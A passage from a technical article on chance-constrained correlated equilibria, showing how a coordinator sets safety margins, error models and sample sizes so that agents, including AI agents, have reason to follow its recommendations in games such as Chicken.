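Im and colleagues chose this definition partly because it keeps the problem linear. They compare it with robust methods, which require obedience to be in each agent's interest for every error within some set, and which often lead to harder, nonconvex problems. A worst-case requirement would also be impossible to meet here unless the coordinator limited the errors it considered, because a normally distributed error can be arbitrarily large. Another concept, the Bayes correlated equilibrium, deals with agents that are themselves uncertain about the state of the world and obey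 if doing so is in their interest on average. In a CC-CE, the agents know their own payoffs and the coordinator is uncertain about them.

### Chicken with a margin

Suppose first that the coordinator needs the same margin κ for both agents. In the earlier notation (m for mutual yielding, r₁ and r₂ for only Agent 1 or only Agent 2 pushing, c for a collision), Agent 1's constraints are

after "yield": m(1 + κ) + r₂(κ − 2) ≤ 0

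after "push": r₁(κ − 1) + c(κ + 2) ≤ 0

Agent 2's are the same with r₁ and r₂ exchanged. Collisions still add nothing to the total payoff and make the second constraint harder to satisfy, so c = 0. The second constraint then requires only that κ is at most 1. The first gives m(1 + κ) ≤ r₂(2 − κ), and because mutual yielding has the highest total payoff, the coordinator makes m as large as this allows. With r₁ = r₂ = r and m + 2r = 1, the solution is

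m = (2 − κ)/(4 + κ) and r = (1 + κ)/(4 + κ)

Each agent's expected payoff is 6m + 9r, which equals (21 + 3κ)/(4 + κ). The last three columns of the table show the confidence level that each margin provides, depending on σ.

| Margin κ | Both yield | Each pushes alone | Payoff per agent | α if σ = 0.5 | α if σ = 1 | α if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
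| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 5.12 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.00 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 4.89 | 93.3% | 77.3% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.80 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| above 1 | no device | no device | – | – | – | – |

Aumann's device with equal chances is the best one for a coordinator that wants a margin of exactly κ = 0.5.

A larger margin makes mutual yielding rarer, because an agent told to yield must face a higher risk of collision if it pushes instead. When the errors are small, this lowers payoffs only slightly. With σ = 0.05, a confidence level of 99% needs a margin of about 0.12 and gives each agent an expected payoff of 5.19. This is 0.06 less than the nominal device would give if agents followed it, but far more than the average of 3 that it gives when small errors lead them to deviate.

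A safety margin can lower one agent's payoff more than the other's. Suppose the coordinator knows Agent 2's payoffs exactly but needs a margin of 1 for Agent 1. The first constraint for Agent 1 becomes 2m ≤ r₂, while the one for Agent 2 is still m ≤ 2r₁. The highest total payoff comes from telling both to yield with probability 2/7, only Agent 1 to push with probability 1/7, and only Agent 2 to push with probability 4/7. Agent 2 then expects 6 and Agent 1 only 3.86. To make Agent 1 yield reliably despite knowing less about its payoffs, the coordinator has Agent 2 push more often, which leaves Agent 1 with less. A coordinator that required equal payoffs could give both agents 4.8, but this would lower the total by about 0.26.

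A margin can also leave the best device unchanged. In the intersection example, when the device alternates between the two drivers, each driver already loses at least 2 by deviating, so the best device is the same for every margin up to 2. For margins above 2, the problem has no solution.

### When no device exists

In Chicken, the recommendation to push limits how large the margin can be. An agent told to push can expect to lose at most 1 by deviating, whatever odds the coordinator chooses. If the margin exceeds 1 for both agents, the coordinator cannot tell either of them to push. It would have to tell both to yield every time, but then each would gain 1 by pushing, which violates the incentive constraints.

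This puts a ceiling on α, called the highest attainable confidence, which is the largest α for which any CC-CE exists in a given game with given errors. In Chicken with equal errors, the ceiling is the α at which κ reaches 1. It equals Φ(1/σ), which is 97.7% for σ = 0.5, 84.1% for σ = 1 and 69.1% for σ = 2. A coordinator that wants 95% confidence must reduce σ to about 0.61, and one that wants 99% must reduce it to about 0.43. For other games of Chicken, 1 is replaced by the smaller of t and s, the two amounts an agent can lose by leaving a pure equilibrium.

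Estimating just one agent's objective more precisely is enough to raise the highest attainable confidence. If σ is 2 for Agent 1 but 0.5 for Agent 2, the maximum is 84.1% instead of 69.1%. At 84.1%, however, the only feasible device has Agent 2 always push and Agent 1 always yield, for payoffs of 7 to Agent 2 and 2 to Agent 1.

Ordinary correlated equilibria have no such ceiling, since every finite game has at least one. Hart and Schmeidler, in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, proved this using linear programming duality, and their proof also explains why a margin can fail. von Stengel, in *Correlated Equilibria*, presents the proof as a contest between the coordinator and an adversary:

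1. The coordinator picks a joint action. The adversary names an agent, one of its actions and an alternative. If the joint action contains the named action, the adversary wins whatever the agent would gain by switching to the alternative. A device is a correlated equilibrium exactly when the adversary cannot expect to win anything against it.
2. Suppose the adversary has to reveal first how often it will name each switch. The coordinator can respond by having each agent randomise independently, with odds that the switches leave unchanged, so that as much probability moves into each action as out of it. Switching then has no effect on the agent's overall behaviour, and the adversary wins exactly zero.
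3. The coordinator can therefore hold the adversary to zero against any plan it knows in advance. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, some single device holds the adversary to zero against all plans.

With a safety margin, the adversary also collects κ whenever the action it named comes up. The response in the second step then no longer keeps the adversary's payoff at zero, so the proof fails. The proof can guarantee a distribution under which agents gain nothing by deviating, but not one under which they lose by deviating.

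A positive margin is possible only if the estimated game has a correlated equilibrium in which an agent would lose by any deviation from any action the coordinator might recommend. *Properties and applications of dual reduction* (Viossat, 2008) calls this a strict correlated equilibrium. The smallest of these losses is an attainable margin. If the estimated game has no strict correlated equilibrium, the coordinator cannot get above 50% confidence, however small its errors are.

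Matching Pennies is such a game. One agent wins 1 from the other if their actions match and loses 1 if they differ. An inspector that wants to check a server at the hour when another agent misuses it is in roughly this situation. Whatever the two agents do, the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. The two agents' deviation gains, weighted by how often each recommendation comes up, therefore add up to zero. The incentive constraints require that none of these gains be positive, so all of them must be exactly zero and no margin can be added.

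Games like this are not rare. In *Tight Correlated Equilibrium*, Nitzan (2005) calls a game tight if every incentive constraint holds with equality in every correlated equilibrium, and shows that the set of tight games has positive measure, so randomly chosen payoffs have a positive probability of producing one. Viossat adds that, for two agents with equally many actions, Nitzan found tight games that remain tight after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. A game with two agents and two actions each is tight if the agents' best responses form a cycle, as in Matching Pennies. If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability of such a cycle is one in eight.

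Competition for shared resources is more favourable, because one agent's use of a resource gives the others a reason to stay away. In their September paper, Im and colleagues simulated three to eight operators of take-off sites for small aircraft, competing for three departure corridors. Staying out of a corridor carried a penalty of between 1 and 6 that varied by operator, and each operator in a corridor received a penalty of 10 for each other operator using it at the same time. With σ = 2 and a confidence level of 95%, the margin was 3.29. No solution existed in 20 of the 600 cases.

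Those were the cases in which every operator's cost of staying out was below 3.29. As in Chicken, no operator then had enough to lose by giving up a corridor, so the coordinator could not safely recommend using one. A single operator with a higher cost would have prevented failure, because the coordinator could have assigned it all three corridors. Failure therefore becomes less likely as the number of operators grows. Im and colleagues' formula gives a failure probability of about 9.6% for three operators and 0.2% for eight.

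### The procedure step by step

A coordinator with estimated payoffs and a σ for each agent can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a confidence level α of at least 50%.
2. Compute κᵢ = σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(α) for each agent.
3. Add κᵢ to every estimated payoff difference in agent i's incentive constraints.
4. Solve the linear program for the best device.
5. If there is a solution, publish the device, draw a joint action from it, and tell each agent its own part in private.
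6. If there is no solution, find the highest attainable confidence by repeating steps 2 to 4 with other values of α. A device that satisfies a large margin also satisfies every smaller one, so the coordinator can halve the remaining range each time. Ten attempts locate the limit between 50% and 100% to within 0.05 percentage points.

If the coordinator in Chicken wants 95% confidence and σ is 1 for both agents, the margin has to be 1.645, and no correlation device satisfies the incentive constraints with a margin that large. The coordinator has four ways to respond.

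It can lower α. At α = 84.1% (κ = 1), each agent expects 4.8 if both obey, still more than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium. But both kinds of recommendation are then at their limits, so the probability that an agent's error makes deviation profitable is 15.9% after either "push" or "yield".

It can reduce σ to 0.61 by learning more about the agents. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, this takes about 2.7 times as many observations.

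The coordinator can pay agents to follow its recommendations. Paying an agent 0.645 each time it follows one reduces every deviation gain by that amount, so the device only has to supply the remaining margin of 1. The extra payment of at least 2ε in Zhang and colleagues' scheme works the same way. To make these payments, the coordinator needs a budget, a way to see what the agents did, and a form of payment that the agents value in the same units as the payoffs.

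Alternatively, it can make no recommendation. In the airport simulations, Im and colleagues found that failures to find a solution became more common as σ rose. When no solution was found, or the computation took longer than the four minutes available, the airlines went back to releasing their aircraft in order of scheduled departure.

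## Choosing a model of the estimation error

A safety margin protects the coordinator only against the kind of error the coordinator assumed when computing it. Im and colleagues assume that each agent has a single error η, which raises or lowers all its deviation gains by the same amount. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it cannot represent a mistake about the agent's payoffs.

### Why one error cannot fit every deviation

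Suppose that Agent 2 yields in Chicken. The coordinator estimates that Agent 1 gains 1 by switching from yielding to pushing, and therefore loses 1 by switching back. If η is 0.3, the model changes the gain to 1.3 and the loss to 0.7. Agent 1 could then switch to pushing and back again and be 0.6 better off, which no set of payoffs allows.

For any two actions a and b, the true gain from switching from a to b is the negative of the true gain from switching from b to a, so the two add up to zero. The coordinator's estimates of them also add up to zero. In the model, the true gains then add up to 2η, so η must be zero.

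The February paper on airports applies η directly to the differences between an airline's costs and uses the same η for every comparison in a round of decisions, so the contradiction is in the published equations. In their March paper, Im and colleagues leave the case where errors differ between deviations to future work.

A mistake about an action's payoff has opposite effects on the estimated gains from switching to that action and switching away from it. If the coordinator underestimates what pushing is worth to Agent 1, it underestimates the agent's gain from pushing when told to yield and overestimates its gain from yielding when told to push.

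### An unknown cost of obeying

The model does make sense if η is the payoff that the agent loses whenever it follows the coordinator's recommendation, with a negative η meaning that it gains by following. When η is positive, pushing is worth less to an agent told to push than to the same agent told to yield. If Agent 2 yields, Agent 1 gains 1 + η by deviating after "yield" and −1 + η by deviating after "push". These gains no longer have to add up to zero, because the agent has heard a different recommendation in each case.

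AI agents could have such costs and benefits. A company might require its agent to get approval for any action an outsider suggests, or a contract might require the agent's operator to pay a fine for each departure from a recommendation. Training could also make a language model more or less inclined to obey, depending on whether it was trained to follow instructions or to distrust those from third parties.

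A single η is right only if this cost is the same for every recommendation. That is plausible for a fixed fine but less so for distrust, since an agent may be more suspicious of "yield", which favours its competitor, than of "push". The coordinator must also know the ordinary payoffs well enough to ignore errors in them. Im and colleagues' normal error has mean zero, so if agents tend to like obeying, the coordinator should estimate the average benefit and subtract it from the deviation gains.

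A coordinator that can pay agents can measure the two kinds of error separately. It holds Agent 2 at "yield", tells Agent 1 to yield, and finds the payment for yielding at which Agent 1 switches from pushing to yielding. It then repeats the search after telling Agent 1 to push. If Agent 1's true payoff is 1.2 higher for pushing than for yielding, and obeying costs it 0.3, the two payments are 1.5 and 0.9. Their average is the payoff difference, and half the gap between them is the cost of obeying.

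### When the published margin is still right

The linear constraints of the CC-CE can be correct even when the coordinator's mistakes are about payoffs. Each chance constraint concerns one deviation, so its margin depends only on how large the error in that deviation gain may be. Suppose the coordinator has misjudged the value of pushing by an amount δ that doesn't depend on what the other agent does. The error in the deviation gain is then δ after "yield" and −δ after "push". If δ is normally distributed with mean zero, −δ has the same distribution, and both constraints need the same margin as before. The devices already calculated for Chicken therefore remain valid under this model, although it changes which constraints fail together.

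This depends on the symmetry of the normal distribution. Im and colleagues also allow skewed errors, for which the shared margin can fail badly. Suppose δ is −0.1 with probability 90% and 0.9 with probability 10%. Its 90% quantile is −0.1, so at a confidence level of 90% the formula permits an estimated deviation gain of up to 0.1. That works after "yield". After "push", the error has the opposite sign, so it is +0.1 with probability 90%. An agent with an estimated gain of 0.1 would then gain 0.2 by deviating, and would do better by obeying with a probability of only 10%.

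If the errors are normal but differ in size, the coordinator can still use the linear program by setting σ to the largest standard deviation among the agent's payoff differences. This choice is safe because a deviation gain is a weighted average of these differences, and the standard deviation of a weighted average never exceeds the largest standard deviation among its terms. However, it can make the margin larger than necessary.

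### Normal errors in each payoff

A more precise model gives every payoff its own error. The coordinator's error in estimating a deviation gain then depends on the device, because the device determines each payoff's weight.

Take Agent 1 after "yield". The left-hand side of its incentive constraint contains four payoffs. Those from pushing have weights m and r₂, and those from yielding have weights −m and −r₂. If the four errors are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, their weighted sum is also normal. Variances add up with squared weights, so the standard deviation of the sum is τ√(2m² + 2r₂²). The constraint becomes

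m − 2r₂ + Φ⁻¹(α) · τ√(2m² + 2r₂²) ≤ 0

In general, let û be the list of agent i's estimated payoffs and d(z) the list of their weights in one incentive constraint. Each weight is zero, a probability from the device, or minus such a probability. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the payoff errors, which records their variances and how they vary together, the constraint is

d(z) · û + Φ⁻¹(α) · ‖Σ^½ d(z)‖ ≤ 0

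The bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If the coordinator recommends the action less often, both terms shrink in proportion, so the margin needs no further weighting.

This is a second-order cone constraint rather than a linear one. The norm of a linear function is convex, so when α is at least 1/2, the devices that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, and standard solvers can find the best one. When α is below 1/2, the quantile is negative and the set may not be convex.

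*Distributionally robust chance-constrained games*, by Singh, Jouini and Lisser, uses a similar formula for a different problem. Each agent is uncertain about its own payoffs and maximises the payoff it can reach with a chosen probability. The agents randomise independently, so the weights are products of unknown probabilities. An agent can still compute its best response to the others with a cone program, but finding a Nash equilibrium requires the global maximum of a harder program. A coordinator avoids that harder program because it chooses the joint probabilities directly.

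### Payoff errors in Chicken

Suppose that each payoff in Chicken has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the coordinator wants 84.1% confidence, for which the quantile is 1. If the coordinator gives equal chances to the three outcomes without a collision, an agent told to yield has even odds that the other was also told to yield. Each of the four payoffs has a weight of 1/2 in the agent's deviation gain, so the gain's standard deviation is 0.5 · √(4 · 1/4) = 0.5. The agent's estimated loss from deviating is also 0.5, which is just enough for 84.1% confidence. This is the same device as the one for a shared error with σ = 0.5.

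The two models differ for an agent told to push. It knows that the other agent will yield, so its deviation gain depends on two payoffs, each with full weight. The standard deviation of that gain is 0.5 · √2, or about 0.71. The agent's estimated loss from deviating is 1, which is 1.41 standard deviations, so the highest attainable confidence is 92.1% instead of 97.7%.

At that limit, the best device tells both agents to yield with probability 3/11 and each to push alone with probability 4/11, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 4.91. A coordinator that used the linear program with σ = 0.71 would reach the same confidence but give each agent only 4.80. The cone program achieves the higher payoff because it accounts for errors that partly cancel when an agent is unsure what the other will do.

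Independent errors are a reasonable assumption if the coordinator estimated each payoff from separate observations, but the errors will often be related. If the coordinator has misjudged how much Agent 1 benefits whenever Agent 2 yields, the same error affects two payoff estimates and cancels in their difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two errors, the standard deviation after "push" falls to 0.5 and the highest attainable confidence returns to 97.7%. With a correlation of −0.5, the highest attainable confidence is 87.6%.

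This precision requires a covariance matrix for each agent's payoff errors. With ten agents and two actions each, every agent has 1,024 payoffs, and its matrix has 524,800 separate entries. The coordinator could not estimate them one by one. It could derive them if it had modelled the payoffs with a few parameters, such as the weights that Abels and colleagues estimated for an agent's own earnings and its partner's. Uncertainty about those parameters would then determine how all the payoff errors vary together.

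### Knowing only the mean and variance

A coordinator that knows the mean and variance of its errors, but not their distribution, can use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of an error of kσ or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound equal to 1 − α gives k = √(α/(1 − α)), which replaces the normal quantile. Singh and colleagues derive the same factor for their agents' payoffs and show that it also works when only an upper bound on the covariance matrix is available.

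| Confidence level α | Margin if errors are normal | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1σ |
| 80% | 0.84σ | 2σ |
| 90% | 1.28σ | 3σ |
| 95% | 1.64σ | 4.36σ |
| 99% | 2.33σ | 9.95σ |

The margin in Chicken can be at most 1. If each deviation gain has a standard deviation of 0.5, k can be at most 2, and the highest attainable confidence is 80%. If each payoff instead has an independent error of 0.5, the highest attainable confidence is 66.7%. To reach 95%, the coordinator would have to reduce σ to 0.23, whereas 0.61 would be enough if the errors were normal.

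Such large margins guard against errors that are usually small but occasionally large. Suppose the error is −0.25 with probability 80% and +1 with probability 20%. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.5, and it eliminates a margin of 1 one time in five. An AI agent could produce such errors if it usually behaves as estimated but its operator sometimes replaces the model. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the probability of an error of at least 1 at 2.3%.

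The mean and covariance may themselves be uncertain, for example because two equally plausible models of an agent's mistakes give different estimates of its payoffs. Singh and colleagues handle this by taking the lowest mean payoff and the largest norm from a finite list of candidates. A coordinator would likewise use the highest estimated deviation gain and the largest norm.

### Payoffs within fixed bounds

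If a coordinator knows every payoff to within ε, it does not need probabilities. Its estimate of a deviation gain is off by at most 2ε, so a margin of κ = 2ε guarantees that no agent can gain by disobeying.

The program remains linear because κ is again a constant. Im and colleagues' objection that robust methods often lead to nonconvex problems does not apply to this simple set of errors. In Chicken, κ can be at most 1, so the coordinator has to know each payoff to within 0.5. Each agent then expects a payoff of 4.80, which rises to 5 if the coordinator knows each payoff to within 0.25.

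Research on games available only through a simulator uses the same factor of two. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves that in an equilibrium of the estimated game, each player can gain at most 2ε by deviating in the true game. The coordinator builds this 2ε margin into the device in advance, so no player can gain by deviating.

This approach differs from the theory of robust games, which Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced in 2006. In those games, the agents don't know their own payoffs, and each maximises its worst-case payoff. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) proves that if such agents are in equilibrium, none could gain more than a limited amount by deviating in the game without uncertainty. That limit measures how much they may forgo because of uncertainty. In the coordinator's problem, the agents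 know their payoffs and will take any available gain, so the coordinator has to design the device to allow for estimation error.

### How many samples secure the bound

The coordinator may be able to sample payoffs, for instance by running the agents' jobs in a simulator with random variation. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error of the average without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If each sample lies within a range of width c, the average of n independent samples is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²/c²).

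The coordinator needs all its estimates to be accurate at once. It can ensure this by dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the payoffs. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives the resulting number of samples for each joint action, where G is the number of payoffs in the game:

n ≥ c² · ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²)

Chicken has eight payoffs, which range from 0 to 7. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 49 · ln(320) / 0.5, or about 566 samples of each joint action. With that many samples, the coordinator can be 95% sure that no agent gains from any deviation. Reducing ε to 0.05 would require about 56,530 samples of each joint action.

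The formula is conservative. If the coordinator treated the averages as normally distributed, 67 samples of each joint action would be enough for 95% confidence in each incentive constraint separately, but not in all of them at once. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) also found that its estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted.

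The number of samples needed per joint action grows slowly with the size of the game, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. If payoffs covered the same range, each joint action would need 1,267 samples, or about 1.3 million in all. Because Hoeffding's inequality eventually requires too much data, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use Rademacher complexity for large games. It estimates from the samples themselves how far off all the averages could be at once.

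The coordinator also has to sample outcomes it never intends to recommend. An agent told to yield obeys because pushing might lead to a collision, so the coordinator must know the agent's payoff from a collision. Without any samples, the only safe assumption is that this payoff could be as high as 7. Pushing would then appear to beat yielding by 5 if the other agent pushes and by 1 if it yields, so the coordinator could never recommend "yield". It therefore needs to sample 566 collisions, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a real computing cluster.

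A coordinator might try to save samples by using early results to focus on the payoffs that matter most. The calculation above does not allow this, because it fixes the number of samples in advance. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses a bound that holds for every number of samples simultaneously, so it remains valid when the coordinator uses earlier results to choose where to sample next. This adds only a small term to the bound, which grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of samples.

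### Drawing whole payoff tables

The scenario approach replaces the distribution of the uncertain quantities with samples drawn from it. The decision-maker finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints in every sample, then bounds the probability that this solution would violate them in a new sample. *A priori data-driven robustness guarantees on strategic deviations from generalised Nash equilibria* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2024) explains that this requires independent samples from the same distribution, but no knowledge of that distribution.

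For a coordinator, a sample would be a complete table of payoffs. Samples could come from past days on which the agents' objectives varied, or from a statistical model of what the agents might want. The coordinator writes the incentive constraints once for each table and solves one linear program containing all of these constraints.

Campi and Garatti published the standard bound for convex problems in 2008. It limits the risk, which here is the chance that a new table gives some agent a reason to disobey. For a program with k free unknowns and N samples, the probability that the risk exceeds v is at most the probability of fewer than k successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability v. Chicken has four joint actions whose probabilities add up to one, so k is 3. With 124 sampled tables, the coordinator can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%.

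This works only if some device satisfies the constraints in all 124 tables. If each payoff has an independent normal error of 0.5, then in about 8% of the tables an agent told to push would do better by yielding, so the program will almost certainly have no solution. With errors of 0.2, the program has a solution more than 99.9% of the time.

For ten agents with two actions each, k rises to 1,023, and the same guarantee needs about 21,500 tables. The coordinator may get a much stronger guarantee from the same tables by solving the program first and then counting the tables that determined the solution. *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory* (Paccagnan and Campi, 2019) extended bounds of this kind from optimisation to equilibrium problems. It simulated 100 electricity buyers, who each chose how much to buy in every hour of the day, using data on demand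 from 500 past days. The bound based on the number of unknowns was useless because there were 2,500 unknowns. But in one case only seven days determined the equilibrium, so each buyer's risk was at most 6.49%, with 99.9999% confidence. The true risks were between 0.11% and 0.16%.

In Paccagnan and Campi's result, however, each buyer minimises the highest cost in the samples, and the bound limits the probability that the buyer's cost turns out higher than that. The result does not concern obedience, because a buyer's cost could stay below that level and the buyer could still wish it had acted differently. Paccagnan and Campi also note that there is rarely an equilibrium that remains one for every possible realisation.

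*Probably Approximately Correct Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Fele and Margellos, 2019) comes closer, bounding the probability that an equilibrium stops being one when another sample enters the game. But its agents also plan for the worst sample, so the new sample matters only if it changes that worst case. An agent that knows its payoffs instead compares its actions under those payoffs alone.

Pantazis and colleagues consider agents that stray from the equilibrium because of habit, bias or limited computing power. They guarantee that uncertain shared limits, such as the capacity of a network, will probably hold anywhere within a chosen region around the equilibrium. This would help a coordinator keep the system safe when agents disobey, but it doesn't give the agents a reason to obey. To get a guarantee about incentives, the coordinator has to include the incentive constraints in the sampled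 program.

### A device for every listed game

Sometimes the coordinator can list the possible games without knowing how likely each one is. *Robust Correlated Equilibrium* (Misra, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2023) defines a robust correlated equilibrium as a device that is a correlated equilibrium in every game on such a list.

In the paper's example, two farms share an irrigation channel that can supply only one of them at a time. Each farm's controller opens or closes a valve. If both valves are closed, each farm has a cost of 1. If only one is open, its farm has no cost and the other farm has a cost of 5, or 7.5 in a drought. If both are open, the channel runs dry and each farm has a cost of 8. This is a game of Chicken in which closing the valve means yielding.

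Misra and colleagues start with the device that gives equal probability to the three outcomes in which at least one valve is closed. In normal weather, a controller told to close its valve has an expected cost of 3 if it obeys and 4 if it doesn't. In a drought, the expected cost of obeying rises to 4.25 while that of disobeying stays at 4, so the controller opens the valve.

The best robust device keeps both valves closed with probability 0.2 and opens each one alone with probability 0.4. A controller told to close is then indifferent between obeying and disobeying in a drought, and strictly prefers to obey in normal weather. This protection raises each farm's expected cost in normal weather to 2.2, from 1.6 under the best device for normal weather alone. If the coordinator could observe the weather before drawing its recommendations, it could use a different device for each case and avoid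 most of this increase.

A robust correlated equilibrium need not exist. If pushing is always better in one listed game and yielding is always better in another, no recommendation can satisfy both. Misra and colleagues prove that a robust correlated equilibrium exists exactly when every group of n games has a device in common, where n is the number of joint actions. For two farms with two actions each, n is four, so every group of four games must be checked, however long the list is. A single linear program with all the constraints would also determine whether the equilibrium exists, and would produce the device if it does.

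Payoffs within fixed bounds are a special case. If each of eight payoffs can be too high or too low by up to ε, the list has 256 extreme tables. A device that works for all of them also works for every table in between, and the linear program with a margin of 2ε finds such a device without listing them.

Misra and colleagues also propose a rule that controllers could use to learn such an equilibrium without a coordinator. Each controller sees only its own costs and shifts towards actions it regrets not having taken. In simulations of pumps in a water network, the controllers' regret approached zero. But low regret does not show that play is robust, because regret averages over the disturbances. Suppose normal weather and drought are equally likely, and the farms keep both valves closed 1.75 times as often as they open either one alone. A controller that cannot observe the weather has no regret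 on average about closing its valve, yet in every drought it would gain by opening it. A learning rule can even eliminate average regret when no robust device exists.

### Comparing the models

The choice of model depends mainly on what the coordinator could measure. In the table, the percentages for the first four models apply to each incentive constraint separately, while the guarantees in the remaining rows cover all the constraints together.

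| Model of the error | What the coordinator needs | Type of program | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cost or benefit of obeying | σ for each agent | Linear | Confidence up to 97.7% if σ = 0.5 |
| Independent normal errors in payoffs | Standard deviation of each payoff error | Second-order cone | Up to 92.1% if each is 0.5 |
| Any error in the deviation gain with known mean and variance | Mean and σ for each agent | Linear | Up to 80% if σ = 0.5 |
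| Any independent errors in payoffs with known mean and variance | Mean and variance of each payoff error | Second-order cone | Up to 66.7% if each standard deviation is 0.5 |
| Every payoff within ε | A reliable bound ε | Linear | Obedience certain to pay if ε is at most 0.5 |
| Sampled payoffs with a known range | 566 samples of each joint action | Linear | 95% confidence that obedience pays |
| Scenario approach | 124 independent payoff tables | Linear, with constraints for every table | 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, if a device exists |
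| Robust correlated equilibrium | A complete list of possible payoff tables | Linear, with constraints for every table | Obedience pays in every listed table, if a device exists |

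## What the stated probability covers

The definition of a CC-CE applies α to each incentive constraint separately. Setting α at 90% therefore doesn't justify 90% confidence that no agent profits from deviating, since that would require all the constraints to hold at once. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained optimisation, calls a requirement on each constraint separately an individual chance constraint. A joint chance constraint, which requires all the conditions to hold together with the stated probability, is harder to deal with.

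### All recommendations to one agent

If each agent has a single error η, as Im and colleagues assume, the distinction makes no difference for that agent. In Chicken with σ = 0.5 and the device that gives equal chances to the three outcomes without a collision, the coordinator estimates that Agent 1 loses 0.5 by deviating after "yield" and 1 by deviating after "push". Both recommendations are worth obeying whenever η is below 0.5, so both constraints hold together with probability 84.1%, the same as for "yield" alone. In any game, all of such an agent's constraints hold together with probability at least α.

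This is no longer true if the coordinator has misjudged payoffs. Suppose its error about the value of pushing has a standard deviation of 0.5, and it uses the largest possible margin, κ = 1. Agent 1 has reason to disobey "yield" if pushing is worth at least 1 more than estimated, and to disobey "push" if it is worth at least 1 less. Each of these errors has a probability of 2.3%, so the probability that the agent has reason to obey is 97.7% for each recommendation. The two errors cannot both happen, so the probability that it has reason to obey both recommendations is 95.4%. If every payoff has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probabilities for the device with equal chances are 84.1% for "yield", 92.1% for "push" and 76% for both.

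Because an agent hears only one recommendation per round, the coordinator can still expect each agent to follow its recommendation in the next round alone with probability at least α. The lower figure applies to the stronger claim that an agent would follow any recommendation it might hear.

### From one agent to all of them

If the errors of n agents are independent, the probability that all of them have reason to obey can be as low as αⁿ. In Chicken with σ = 0.5, the probability that both agents have reason to obey is 25% with no margin, 71% with κ = 0.5 and 96% with κ = 1.

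To reach 95% for the whole group, the coordinator can set α to the nth root of 0.95. Alternatively, it can use the union bound (also called Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality). Under this bound, the probability that at least one agent has reason to deviate is at most the sum of the agents' separate probabilities. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among ten agents leaves 0.5% each, so α must be 99.5%. The table gives both figures, assuming a single normal error per agent.

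| Agents | Obedience pays for all if α = 90% | α for 95% overall, by the product | α for 95% overall, by the union bound | Margin by the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% | 1.64σ |
| 2 | 81% | 97.47% | 97.50% | 1.96σ |
| 3 | 73% | 98.30% | 98.33% | 2.13σ |
| 6 | 53% | 99.15% | 99.17% | 2.39σ |
| 10 | 35% | 99.49% | 99.50% | 2.58σ |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 3.29σ |

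The margin grows slowly because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. A coordinator that knows only the mean and variance of its errors needs a much larger margin, 14.1σ for 99.5% confidence. In Chicken, 95% confidence in both agents together requires σ to be at most 0.51, compared with 0.61 for 95% confidence in each separately.

If the errors are in the payoffs, the coordinator should divide the 5% among constraints rather than agents. An agent with k actions has k(k − 1) constraints, so ten agents with five actions apiece have 200 in total. Each constraint then needs a confidence level of 99.975% and a margin of 3.48 standard deviations.

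These figures are lower bounds on the joint probability, which equals the product only if every agent has a constraint at its limit. Im and colleagues count a trial as a failure if any airline deviates. With six airlines and α = 90%, the product would allow failures in 47% of trials, but the measured failure rates were much lower.

The coordinator can divide the permitted chance of failure unequally between the agents. Suppose that in Chicken σ is 0.55 for Agent 1 and 0.4 for Agent 2, and the coordinator wants 95% confidence in both together. If each agent is allowed a 2.5% chance of failure, Agent 1's margin is 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1 for an agent told to push. The only feasible device then has Agent 2 always push, which gives Agent 1 a payoff of 2 and Agent 2 a payoff of 7. If Agent 1 is instead allowed 4% and Agent 2 1%, both margins are below 1, and the agents can expect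 payoffs of about 4.8 and 4.9.

The coordinator can also find the margin by simulation. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) solve a problem once for each of many trial margins. They test each solution on a large separate set of sampled scenarios, count how often all the constraints hold at once, and keep the best solution that passes. On knapsack, matching and shortest-path problems, these solutions were on average within 0.04% of the best any method found. Formulas that guarantee feasibility in advance, including one based on Bonferroni's inequality, gave solutions several percent worse. A coordinator could use the same simulation method with sampled errors for all its agents, if it knows how those errors vary together.

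### Agents built on the same model

The errors are unlikely to be independent if several agents run on the same language model, or if the coordinator used the same method to study them all. The table gives results for ten agents with α = 90% when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Obedience pays for all ten | At least five have reason to deviate |
|---|---|---|
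| 0 | 35% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

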